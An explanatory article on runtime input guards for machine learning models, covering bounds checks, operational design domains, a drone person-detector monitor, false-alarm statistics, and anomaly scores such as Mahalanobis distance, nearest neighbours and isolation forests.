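# Checking each input against bounds and a reference data set before a machine learning model acts on it

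## What does an input guard do, and why does a learned model need one?

An input guard checks each input to a machine learning model and either accepts it or raises an alarm before anything uses the model's output. It compares the input with something fixed in advance, such as numerical limits or stored examples that engineers know to be good. Much of the literature calls this component a runtime monitor. Researchers have built guards for models that read X-rays, find runways in camera images and diagnose crop disease.

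Programmers write ordinary software as instructions. To make a learned model, engineers assemble a training set of examples, often with the right answer attached to each, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the examples as closely as it can get them. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) draws this contrast for aviation, rail and cars, where data rather than instructions determine how a learned component behaves. So nobody has specified what the model should do with an input unlike the examples, but it still produces an output. A classifier with ten categories, for example, computes ten numbers for any grid of pixels and picks the category with the largest number.

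Developers often assume that the inputs a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption. An input from outside that distribution is out-of-distribution, or OOD. RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, gives the example of a model trained to classify English restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It should not be used to judge a review in Hungarian, but it will still classify one. Cameras on farms also capture weeds, tomato plants and wandering village animals, and according to *Knowledge-guided multi-task learning with cascade out-of-distribution rejection for rice leaf disease diagnosis*, classifiers often label these as one of the crop diseases they were trained to recognize.

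### Failing silently

A model's wrong answers do more harm when they come without a warning. *Loud or Silent?* (2026), which analyses how clinical models fail, distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. In a loud failure, the output shows uncertainty, and a monitor can catch it. In a silent failure, the model is wrong but its output is far from the boundary between one answer and another, so nothing flags it.

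A classifier can give a high probability to a meaningless input, so its probabilities are not a reliable measure of doubt. They come from the softmax, the final step, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. On average, the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. This happens partly because the softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, which turns a modest lead in the scores into a large lead in probability. With two categories, a lead of three points already gives a probability of 95%.

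The model's confidence is still useful. The main finding of the same paper is that probabilities for unfamiliar inputs tend to be lower than those for inputs the model gets right, even when both are high, so ranking inputs by confidence often separates the two groups fairly well. But this method has a limit, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved for a very common family of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions of the input. If almost any input *x* is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, αx eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on,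 the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to α, so the probability of the top answer tends to 1.

The theorem needs only a weak condition, that no two categories have the same linear part in any region. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. For inputs without such a range, any check that reads only the classifier's output can fail, because the most unusual inputs can receive the most confident predictions. A crude check on the input itself, such as an upper limit, would stop an input at a thousand times its normal size even if the network classified it with high confidence.

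The strategy works more generally only if the inputs on which a model fails look different from the rest. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) reports one case where they do. Its model predicts a processor's performance from eight hardware counters. The out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs on which it failed had a visibly different distribution from the training data on all eight counters, a pattern that random failures would not show. No single counter was enough to detect the failures, however, which suggests that a guard with one limit per measurement may miss many of them.

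### The steps of a check

A guard that uses bounds, the lowest and highest accepted values for each measured quantity, can be very short. *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* describes models that predict statistical cut-offs for pooled brain-imaging experiments. They predicted well on unseen data, except on one real dataset whose experiments reported many more brain locations than any simulated experiment in training. The developers knew the exact range of every feature in their training data, so they could set limits within which they were willing to vouch for the model's accuracy. For instance, a dataset must contain between 10 and 150 experiments, and no experiment may have more than 300 subjects. A dataset of 200 experiments is therefore ineligible, regardless of what the model would predict.

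The other design compares the input with a reference set, a fixed collection of known-good inputs that is often all or part of the training data. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* gives a worked example with a chest X-ray classifier. Given an X-ray of a foot, the classifier output "No finding", its label for a chest with nothing wrong. The guard then took the following steps.

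1. It took the activations for this one image, the numbers that the network computes in its inner layers.
2. It compared each activation with the average for known-good chest images, scaling the difference by how much that activation normally varies.
3. It combined the differences into one anomaly score, a number that is higher the further an input departs from the reference set. The foot scored 71.65.
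4. It compared the score with a threshold of 55.56, which the researchers had set so that 95% of a sample of 400 known-good images fell below it.
5. The score exceeded the threshold, so the guard raised an alarm.

The full guard also computed three scores from the classifier's output and raised an alarm if any of the four crossed its limit. One of the three, a measure of how undecided the output was, was 0.26 for the foot image, below its threshold of 0.30, so it would not have raised an alarm on its own. Across 400 chest images and 400 images of limbs, the combined guard caught every limb. That is encouraging, but limbs are an easy test, and a chest image from an unfamiliar scanner or one showing a disease absent from training would be much harder to catch.

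Bounds and reference sets are often used together. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, visual disorder) and amount of edges in every image used to train a runway detector. They then flagged any new image with at least one of these values in the extreme tails of the training data. Their bounds came from the reference set, but bounds can also come from the operational design domain, the written specification of the conditions under which a system is designed to work.

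An alarm means only that the input does not fit the bounds or the reference data. The model might still have answered correctly. Inputs that a particular model gets wrong are called out-of-model-scope, and they overlap only partly with unfamiliar inputs.

### One input or a whole stream

Drift tests, by contrast, check whether a batch of recent inputs as a whole still resembles the reference set.

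Checks on single inputs and checks on batches catch different problems. Suppose a temperature sensor's readings in training had an average of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the true average has since risen to 21. A single reading of 21 is half a standard deviation from the old average, so it looks ordinary. But the average of 400 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 2/√400, or 0.1 degrees, so a batch average of 21 is ten standard deviations from 20 and the drift is obvious. By contrast, one foot X-ray among ten thousand chest X-rays will hardly change any average, but a check on that single image can stop it.

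A method that works for one of these two jobs may therefore not work well for the other. RBC Borealis describes a test that fits a probability model to the training data and checks whether a new batch is, on average, about as probable under that model as the training data. The test performs worse when the batch is a single example, but a guard has to judge each example on its own before the system acts on it.

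### New appearances and new things

Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways, and guards differ in which they catch. *Covariate shift* is a change in how familiar things appear, and *semantic shift* is the arrival of new kinds of things. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each. At night, the categories may all be familiar, but performance can be expected to drop. A bicycle is an unknown concept to a system that never had a category for it, regardless of the lighting.

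Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes while p(*y*|*x*), the relation between inputs *x* and correct labels *y*, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list causes including blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers anticipated, and software that expects Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Under semantic shift, the labels themselves change. If a car developed for Europe encounters a Chinese traffic sign whose meaning is not among the model's possible answers, the model cannot classify it correctly.

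Simple measurements can reveal a covariate shift, since fog or darkness changes the brightness and contrast of the whole image. They are much less useful for detecting a semantic shift, because a bicycle at noon is about as bright as other objects in the same light. Dario and colleagues point out that detecting a semantic shift takes a method complex enough to interpret what the image contains.

Hodge and colleagues also count "concept shift" as semantic. In concept shift, the correct answer for an input changes while the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, as when a hospital revises its criteria for a diagnosis. No check on inputs can therefore detect it.

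Papers use the term "semantic shift" differently. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, use it for known categories in unusual forms, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector learned from summer pictures. When a dog crosses the road in front of a model with no category for dogs, they call it "novelty" instead. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey that sets out a common taxonomy for the field, uses "semantic shift" more broadly to include new categories.

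### Counting the mistakes

A guard can make two kinds of error. It can raise an alarm on an input it should have accepted (a false alarm) or accept an input it should have stopped (a miss). For example, a hypothetical guard has seen 10,000 inputs, of which 100 were anomalous.

| | Alarm | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous inputs | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Normal inputs | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 | 9,900 |

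The detection rate, or true positive rate, is 90/100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is 495/9,900, or 5%. Despite these rates, only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are genuine, because normal inputs are so much more common. Accuracy would mislead even more, because a guard that never raised an alarm would score 99%, while this guard scores 94.95%.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more anomalies but also produces more false alarms. To compare anomaly scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalous ones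 score 3 and 5. The anomalous input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used only the network's confidence to separate the digits and random noise described above, and obtained an AUROC of 0.90 even though that confidence averaged 91% on noise. The AUROC drops when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones. The researchers also tested a model that labels parts of speech and was trained on newspaper text. Its confidence separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for blog articles, which are closer to newspaper style.

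AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so many papers also report the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate. The usual version, FPR95, is the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing safety requirements in this form, because a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" gives engineers nothing to measure.

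Readers of these figures need to know which class counts as positive. Swapping the classes doesn't change the AUROC, but it turns FPR95 into a miss rate, the share of anomalous inputs that get through when 95% of normal inputs do. For the guard in the table, this miss rate is 10%. Under the first definition, the guard would need a lower threshold to catch 95 anomalies, and its false-alarm rate would stay at 5% or rise.

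### Where the idea came from

Statisticians looked for outliers long before learned models existed, mainly to remove suspect observations already mixed into their data before computing an average or a standard deviation. One-class classification, a term that Moya and Hush coined in 1996, instead starts from a clean collection of normal examples and tests whether a new one belongs with them. It suited helicopter gearboxes and nuclear plants, where records of normal operation are plentiful and records of catastrophic failure are scarce. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to the neighbouring fields of novelty detection and open-set recognition. In open-set recognition, a classifier identifies the categories it was trained on and flags inputs that belong to none of them.

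Safety engineers use monitors that check measured quantities against rules that experts derive from a hazard analysis. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a mobile robot must not hit people, so the monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses. This rule only compares two lengths, so an engineer can verify it. But a self-driving car that should stop for pedestrians and only slow down for moving vehicles has to identify the obstacle. The laser does not provide that information, and the pixels of a camera image contain no similarly simple quantity to set a limit on.

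## How are bounds on inputs chosen and checked?

When an input contains simple quantities, such as an altitude, a temperature or a customer's age, engineers can take limits for them from physics and engineering, the operational design domain, or the reference set.

Physical and engineering limits apply regardless of the model. An age cannot be negative, and an aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which it can fly safely. These limits cause few false alarms, because a value beyond them nearly always means a sensor or the machine has a fault. But they are loose, so a check for negative ages would still accept a customer aged 140. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes data checks at Meta, calls checks of this kind necessary but not sufficient, since most machine learning pipelines already have some and still suffer from corrupted data.

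The operational design domain (ODD) gives tighter limits. The term has two meanings, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) explains. Carmakers use it for the conditions in which the whole automated system should work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls those conditions the operational domain and keeps "ODD" for the machine learning component, whose limits are often narrower. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) wrote both for an air taxi that uses a camera and a neural network to look for people on its landing pad. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, give these limits:

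| | Aircraft (operational domain) | Person detector (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

Each row has a reason. From high up, a person covers only a few pixels. Speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera changes a person's shape in it. The team chose the exact numbers using the available training data and engineering judgement. It adopted a speed range of up to 10 m/s because its drones regularly fly at those speeds and the first test images were clear, though the detector may well still work at 12 m/s.

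The third method sets the bounds at the minimum and maximum of each quantity in the reference set, or at chosen quantiles to cut off the extreme tails. It works even for quantities that physics does not limit, such as the amount of edges in an image. But Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the bounds will include unsafe conditions if they are in the reference set and exclude safe conditions that nobody recorded.

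The written domain and the data can differ widely. Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 training images for their runway detector with a written "landing cone", which sets six ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation. Only 64% of the images lay inside, so the researchers removed the rest before training. Christensen and colleagues reconstructed the domain of an aircraft collision-avoidance system from 622,110 recorded states. At their chosen threshold, the reconstruction included only 59% of the test points inside the known domain, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of it.

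### The box test

Bounds on *d* quantities form a box. An input *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*_d) lies inside it if

*l*_j ≤ *x*_j ≤ *u*_j for every *j* from 1 to *d*,

where *l*_j and *u*_j are the lower and upper bounds on quantity *j*.

The guard stores 2*d* numbers and makes at most 2*d* comparisons. With ten sensors, that is at most twenty comparisons, however many reference examples were used to set the limits. The reconstruction by Christensen and colleagues takes far more computation in its basic form, because it compares every new input with every stored point. A box test is also easy to explain, because an engineer can see which quantity crossed which limit.

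Whoever sets a bound must also decide whether a value equal to it passes. The range check in Great Expectations' *Expectation Gallery*, a catalogue of ready-made data checks, accepts such a value unless the user asks for a strict comparison. If the bounds are the minimum and maximum observed in the reference data, a strict comparison would reject the examples that set them.

A controller might read the speed of a pump and the flow of water through it. Engineers standardise each reading by subtracting its average in the reference set and dividing by its standard deviation. If speed averages 1,500 revolutions per minute with a standard deviation of 100, and flow averages 40 litres per minute with a standard deviation of 5, then bounds of plus and minus 3 on the standardised readings accept speeds from 1,200 to 1,800 revolutions per minute and flows from 25 to 55 litres per minute.

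Now the pump runs at 1,700 and delivers 30 litres. In standardised units the input is (2, −2). Both readings are well within their bounds, so the guard accepts the input. But a pump that turns faster should move more water, so high speed with low flow suggests a blocked pipe. The box test misses this because it checks each reading separately. A distance score that accounts for how speed and flow vary together can flag the combination.

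Engineers could instead add a rule for the combination, for instance that flow must be above average whenever speed is more than one standard deviation above average. EASA's definition of an ODD allows such rules, since the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. However, Christensen and colleagues observe that while the range of a single parameter can be quite evident, the connections between parameters are often almost impossible to define beforehand, for example where they depend on the weather.

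A tighter shape around the data can still accept inputs from regions where there is no data. Christensen and colleagues excluded a region of the collision-avoidance data and fitted a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the remaining points. The hull accepted 55% of test points from the excluded region. A box around the same points always contains their convex hull, so it would have accepted at least as many.

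### Widening the bounds

Engineers often add a margin so that slightly unusual but harmless inputs can pass. If the pump's speed follows a normal distribution, bounds of ±3 reject 0.27% of ordinary speeds, bounds of ±3.5 reject 0.05%, and bounds of ±4 reject 0.006%. Wider bounds also let more faults pass. A flow of 23 litres per minute, or −3.4 in standardised units, raises an alarm with the original bounds but not with bounds of ±3.5.

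A margin removes a smaller share of false alarms when extreme values are more common. For a normal distribution, moving the bounds from 3 to 3.5 removes about five-sixths of the false alarms. If the chance of exceeding a value is inversely proportional to that value, the same move removes only one-seventh of them.

Even a modest margin on each bound adds a great deal of space when there are many quantities. If engineers extend each range by 10% of its width at both ends, each side of the box becomes 1.2 times as long. The volume then grows by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, with ten quantities and by a factor of about 83 million with a hundred. If the original bounds were the minimum and maximum of each quantity in the reference set, that set contains no examples from the added space.

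### How often an observed range raises a false alarm

Suppose that a guard uses the minimum and maximum of *n* reference values as its bounds, and a fresh value arrives from the same distribution. If all *n* + 1 values are independent and no two are equal, each of them is equally likely to be the largest. The fresh value therefore has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) of being the largest, and the same chance of being the smallest. It falls outside the bounds in exactly these two cases, so

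P(false alarm) = 2/(*n* + 1).

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. With 1,000 reference values the rate is 2/1,001, or about 0.2%.

That is for one feature. The guard accepts an input only if every feature is within its bounds, so with *d* independent features the rate is

1 − (1 − 2/(*n* + 1))^*d*.

| Independent features | False-alarm rate with 1,000 reference examples |
|---|---|
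| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

A guard with a thousand features would therefore reject most normal inputs, even though the limits on each feature accept 99.8% of them. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would take about 200,000 reference examples. The rate is usually lower when features are correlated, because their false alarms tend to fall on the same inputs. If all thousand features were copies of one measurement, the rate would be 0.2%, the same as for a single feature.

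These rates are averages over all the reference sets that engineers might have collected, so the rate for any one set can be lower or higher. For a single feature, about 4% of reference sets with 1,000 values would produce bounds with an actual false-alarm rate above 0.5%.

A single corrupt record can also distort the minimum or maximum. If one record wrongly gives an altitude of 9,999 metres, that becomes the upper bound, and no realistic altitude will exceed it. Quantiles avoid this problem but raise more false alarms, because they deliberately exclude some valid data. Cutting 1% from each end of the reference data gives a false alarm rate of about 2% for one feature and 18% for ten independent features.

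The formula also requires independent reference examples, and large datasets often contain many near-copies. Dario and colleagues set limits on four properties of runway images, using a threshold of 1% for each. Even if that meant 1% at each end of a property's range, the four checks together should reject at most about 8% of new images from the same distribution. They rejected 19% of 2,212 new test images. The 6,410 training images showed only 22 runways, and the test images showed 79 others. Pictures of the same runway look much alike, so the training set probably contained far less variety than its size suggests.

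### Types, units and missing values

A range check is useful only if the value exists and means what the engineers think it means. Data-validation software tests this with a schema, which describes what each input should contain. These checks matter because errors in the input data can cancel out the benefits of a faster or more accurate model, as *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues.

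TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source tool, checks data against a schema that lists the expected features, the type of each, how many values each should have, how often it must be present and which values are allowed. The tool can infer a first version of the schema from reference data, though its guide strongly advises users to review it. In the guide's example, every record must contain exactly one payment type, as text from a known list. The tool reports the value "Prcard" as an anomaly, and an engineer then decides whether it is an error or a new kind of payment that belongs on the list.

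Some numbers need a list of allowed values too. If the valid codes for a machine's operating mode are 1, 2 and 7, a code of 5 lies between the minimum and maximum but has no meaning. TensorFlow's reference list of anomalies includes a related case, in which a feature that should be true or false contains an integer above 1.

Settings that suit a whole dataset can be wrong for a guard that checks each input. The range check in Great Expectations has an option called "mostly", which sets the fraction of values that must pass. If it is set to 0.99, a column of 1,000 values passes even when ten are out of range. That may be sensible for preparing training data, but a guard must stop all ten. TensorFlow's tool can check either a whole dataset or individual examples.

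Some bounds checks accept missing values. Many programs mark a missing reading with NaN, short for "not a number", and in standard computer arithmetic any test of whether NaN is above or below a bound returns false. A guard that raises an alarm only when a reading is below the lower bound or above the upper bound will therefore accept NaN. A guard that accepts only readings between the bounds will reject it. Neither guard will detect a missing reading that earlier software has replaced with an average. For the pump, a missing flow would then become 0 in standardised units and look like a normal reading. The check for missing values therefore has to come before any such replacement.

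A reading in the wrong unit usually has the right type, so only the range check can catch it, and only if the mistake moves the number out of range. For example, if the check accepts temperatures from 0 to 50 °C and a sensor reports 5 °C in Fahrenheit, the check accepts the resulting value of 41.

### A monitor for a landing air taxi

The DLR team tested its person detector on a six-rotor drone that stood in for the air taxi, with mannequins in place of people. Its monitor had five parts, as Torens and colleagues describe:

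- The altitude monitor subtracted the height of the terrain, taken from a map, from the drone's satellite-based altitude.
- The speed monitor read the drone's velocity.
- The camera-angle monitor used the drone's own tilt, because the camera was fixed to it.
- The geofence monitor checked that the drone stayed within four partly overlapping areas of the airfield, where the background was uniform. Beyond the airfield were trees, streets and houses, which would have made detection harder.
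- The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges.

A software switch treated the detections as trustworthy only if every check passed. An operator on the ground saw the video with the detections and warnings drawn on it. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so an alarm could not by itself stop a landing.

In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues explain how to turn the written limits into rules that a computer can check.

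1. Engineers describe the operating conditions as a tree in a graphical tool. The branches cover the weather, the surroundings and the drone, and individual entries have permitted ranges.
2. The tool exports the tree as a text file. The entry for altitude has limits of 20 and 50 metres, and also warning limits of 25 and 45 metres. Warnings of this kind can give a pilot time to react before the drone leaves the ODD.
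3. A program converts each limit into a rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of measurements.
4. An engineer matches each quantity in the model to a column in the drone's log files. This step is still manual.
5. The engineer corrects for differences in units and starting points. The model gives altitude in metres above the ground, but the log gives it in millimetres above sea level.

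In the published example, the finished rules raise an alarm below 200 and above 230, the original limits plus an offset of 180 metres. Without the last step, a drone hovering at an acceptable 30 metres would be logged at 210,000, and every reading would raise an alarm. The researchers ran the rules on recorded flights and on simulated flights in which they pushed an airliner past its limits. The rules found an altitude violation in the recorded flights.

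This procedure works only for conditions that sensors can measure. Engineers can define "light rain" by droplet size and rainfall rate, but it may be hard to find a sensor that distinguishes cobblestones from concrete. If a required sensor is missing or fails, nobody can establish that the model is inside its ODD, and the researchers conclude that the model cannot be used safely. Dario and colleagues' written domain required clear daylight and good weather, but their data recorded neither, so their monitor checked only the landing cone. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, more recent work from DLR, Torens and Gupta use a simulator with daylight, rain, snow and fog to help refine the limits.

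In twelve test flights in October 2022, the drone recorded 6,993 images, and the team labelled 587 of them by hand. In this sample, 74% of the detections were correct, and the detector found 51% of the mannequins. When the researchers kept only images within the limits for altitude, speed and camera angle, these figures rose to 96% and 87%. The improvement was this large partly because the team deliberately went outside the limits in six of the flights, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. Even within the limits, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins, and these three checks raised no alarm.

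On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so limits on those three properties alone would have missed it. The amount of edges was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 on the comparison flights. Any limit between those two values would have caught every blurred image, at least for this kind of blur over this airfield.

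A box does not always separate good outputs from bad ones so well. Dario and colleagues' landing cone rejected about a fifth of the 2,212 test images. The runway detector was wrong on 22% of the rejected images and 20% of the accepted ones, so the cone did little better than rejecting images at random.

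## How is one input scored against a reference set?

A box test misses the pump's blocked pipe, but a guard can catch it by comparing the whole input with the reference set and computing a single anomaly score. The common scores differ mainly in how they describe the region that the reference examples occupy. Most of them need standardised quantities, because an altitude in millimetres would otherwise outweigh every other measurement.

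### Distance from the centre

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the input *x* to *μ*, the average of the reference examples:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *μ*‖ = √((*x*₁ − *μ*₁)² + … + (*x*_d − *μ*_d)²).

Inputs with equal scores lie on a sphere around the average, so this score suits data that spread equally in all directions. *BERT-AmPEP60* presents a model that predicts how much of an antimicrobial peptide it takes to stop bacteria growing, and uses the score to define which inputs the model applies to. For *E. coli*, the tightest limit tested gave the most accurate predictions but covered only 44% of the data.

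In standardised units, the pump's average reading is (0, 0), and the blocked pipe's reading of (2, −2) is √8, or about 2.83, away from it. But a healthy pump running at 1,700 revolutions per minute and delivering 50 litres per minute has a reading of (2, 2), which is the same distance away, so no threshold on this score can separate the two.

The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936 while working on how to compare skulls, takes account of how the quantities vary together. Its square is

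*D*²(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies in the reference set and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse gives a deviation more weight in directions where the reference data vary little.

Suppose speed and flow have a correlation of 0.9. Each has a variance of 1 after standardisation, so the formula becomes

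*D*² = (*x*₁² − 1.8*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − 0.9²).

The squared distance is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or 80, for the blocked pipe and (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, for the healthy pump. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the squared distance for two quantities exceeds *t* with probability e^(−*t*/2). About 12% of ordinary readings would therefore be further out than the healthy pump, but only about four in a billion billion would be further out than the blocked pipe.

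Leverage is nearly the same measurement under another name. It comes from regression, where it shows how strongly an example at *x* would pull a fitted model towards itself. For a linear model with a constant term and *n* reference examples,

*h*(*x*) = 1/*n* + *D*²(*x*)/(*n* − 1).

A common warning level is three times the average leverage, which is *p*/*n* for a model with *p* parameters and *n* reference readings. With 1,000 pump readings and three parameters (a constant and one slope for each quantity), the warning level is 0.009. The healthy pump's reading has a leverage of 0.005, and the blocked pipe's reading has a leverage of 0.081.

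Both scores assume that the reference data form one cloud shaped like an ellipse. If a pump only idles or runs at full speed, its average speed lies between the two. An input at that average would score near zero, even though the pump never runs at that speed. A few corrupt records can also inflate Σ and make real faults look ordinary. With *d* or fewer reference examples, Σ has no inverse.

### Tilted boxes and hulls

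Engineers can also keep the box test but rotate the box to line up with the directions in which the data vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions. The first component points in the direction of greatest variance, and each later one points in the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. For the pump, the first component is (speed + flow)/√2, with a variance of 1.9, and the second is (speed − flow)/√2, with a variance of 0.1. Bounds at three standard deviations are ±4.1 on the first and ±0.95 on the second. The blocked pipe has a value of 2.83 on the second component, which is outside the bounds and raises an alarm. The healthy pump has 2.83 on the first and 0 on the second, so it passes.

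This works only if the guard keeps the second component. People often use PCA to discard components with little variance, but the blocked pipe has a value of exactly 0 on the first component, so it would look normal on that component alone.

A convex hull fits the data more closely than either box. An input lies inside it if some weighted average of the reference examples equals the input:

*x* = *λ*₁*x*₁ + … + *λ*_n*x*_n, with every *λ*_i ≥ 0 and *λ*₁ + … + *λ*_n = 1.

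Here *x*₁ to *x*_n are whole reference examples. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can search for such weights. The basic test gives only a yes or a no.

A hull can include regions that contain no reference examples, as with the collision-avoidance data. It can also exclude new inputs from the same distribution as the reference examples. Such an input falls outside the hull exactly when it would be a corner of the hull around all *n* + 1 points, so the false-alarm rate is the average number of corners of that hull divided by *n* + 1. With a single quantity, the two corners are the minimum and the maximum, which gives the rate of 2/(*n* + 1) for an observed range. With more quantities, a larger share of the points are corners, so the rate rises.

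### Comparing with individual examples

A guard need not summarise the reference set at all. It can store every example and measure how far a new input is from the closest ones. With *k* nearest neighbours, the score is the average distance

*s*(*x*) = (‖*x* − *x*₍₁₎‖ + … + ‖*x* − *x*₍ₖ₎‖)/*k*,

where *x*₍₁₎ to *x*₍ₖ₎ are the *k* closest reference examples. Some versions use only the distance to the *k*-th. This score can follow a cloud of any shape. For the pump with two operating modes, an input halfway between them is far from every stored example and gets a high score.

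The choice of *k*, the number of neighbours used, matters when examples are rare. With *k* = 1, a single corrupt record makes every input close to it look normal. With *k* = 5, a harmless start-up phase that appears only three times in the reference set looks unusual, because two of the five neighbours must come from elsewhere in the set.

A nearest-neighbour guard needs more storage and computation than the Mahalanobis distance. For ten quantities, the Mahalanobis distance needs 10 averages and 55 distinct entries of the covariance matrix. A nearest-neighbour guard with 100,000 reference examples stores a million numbers, and a simple search computes 100,000 distances for every input. Search trees can reduce the number of distances computed when there are few quantities.

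Kernel density estimation also uses every example, but it measures how crowded the neighbourhood is. It places a small bump, the kernel, on each reference example and averages their heights at *x*:

*p*(*x*) = (*K*(*x* − *x*₁) + … + *K*(*x* − *x*_n))/*n*.

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, turned this density into an anomaly score between 0 and 1:

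*s*(*x*) = 1 − *p*(*x*)/*p*_max,

where *p*_max is the highest density at any reference example. An input in the most crowded region scores 0. Their kernel drops to exactly zero beyond a certain width, so an input with no reference example within that width scores 1. One advantage over the distance to the nearest example is that an input beside a lone outlier scores higher than one beside hundreds of examples. A drawback of this kernel is that an input just beyond its reach and one a thousand times further away both score 1.

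The estimate depends on the width of the bumps. If they are very narrow, the density falls almost to zero between neighbouring reference examples, so ordinary inputs look strange. Very wide bumps hide gaps in the reference data that the method should reveal.

### Trees, spheres and reconstruction

An isolation forest does not measure distance. To build each of its trees, an algorithm takes a random sample of the reference set, picks a quantity and a cutting point at random, and divides the sample there. It repeats this on each part until every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after few cuts, so *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which compares methods for batteries, describes the score in terms of a short average path. The usual formula is

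*s*(*x*) = 2^(−*h*(*x*)/*c*),

where *h*(*x*) is the average number of cuts over all trees and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size. For samples of 256 examples, *c* is about 10.2. An input that needs only four cuts scores 0.76, while one that needs the expected number scores 0.5.

A forest of 100 trees, each eight levels deep, makes at most 800 comparisons per input, however large the reference set is. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) describe the method's linear scaling with data size as a major advantage over nearest neighbours. But every cut lies within the range of the sample. Two otherwise identical inputs with speeds of 3,000 and 30,000 revolutions per minute therefore follow the same path and get the same score if both speeds exceed anything in the reference set.

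Support vector data description draws a boundary instead. It looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the reference examples, by choosing the centre *a*, radius *R* and allowances *ξ*_i that minimise

*R*² + *C*(*ξ*₁ + … + *ξ*_n), subject to ‖*x*_i − *a*‖² ≤ *R*² + *ξ*_i and *ξ*_i ≥ 0.

An example outside the sphere needs a positive allowance, and *C* sets how heavily that allowance is penalized. A high *C* forces the sphere to include nearly every example, while a low *C* lets it leave out suspect records. The score of an input *x* is ‖*x* − *a*‖² − *R*², which is positive outside the sphere.

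On the raw pump readings, a sphere centred on the average has the same weakness as the plain distance, because it treats (2, −2) and (2, 2) alike. A kernel fixes this by replacing these distances with distances in a transformed space, where a sphere can correspond to a curved boundary around the original data. The guard then needs to store only the examples on or outside the boundary, called support vectors. The closely related one-class support vector machine gives the same boundary with the most common kernel. In the deep variant, a neural network learns the transformation, and *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the result as a hypersphere of minimum volume around the normal data.

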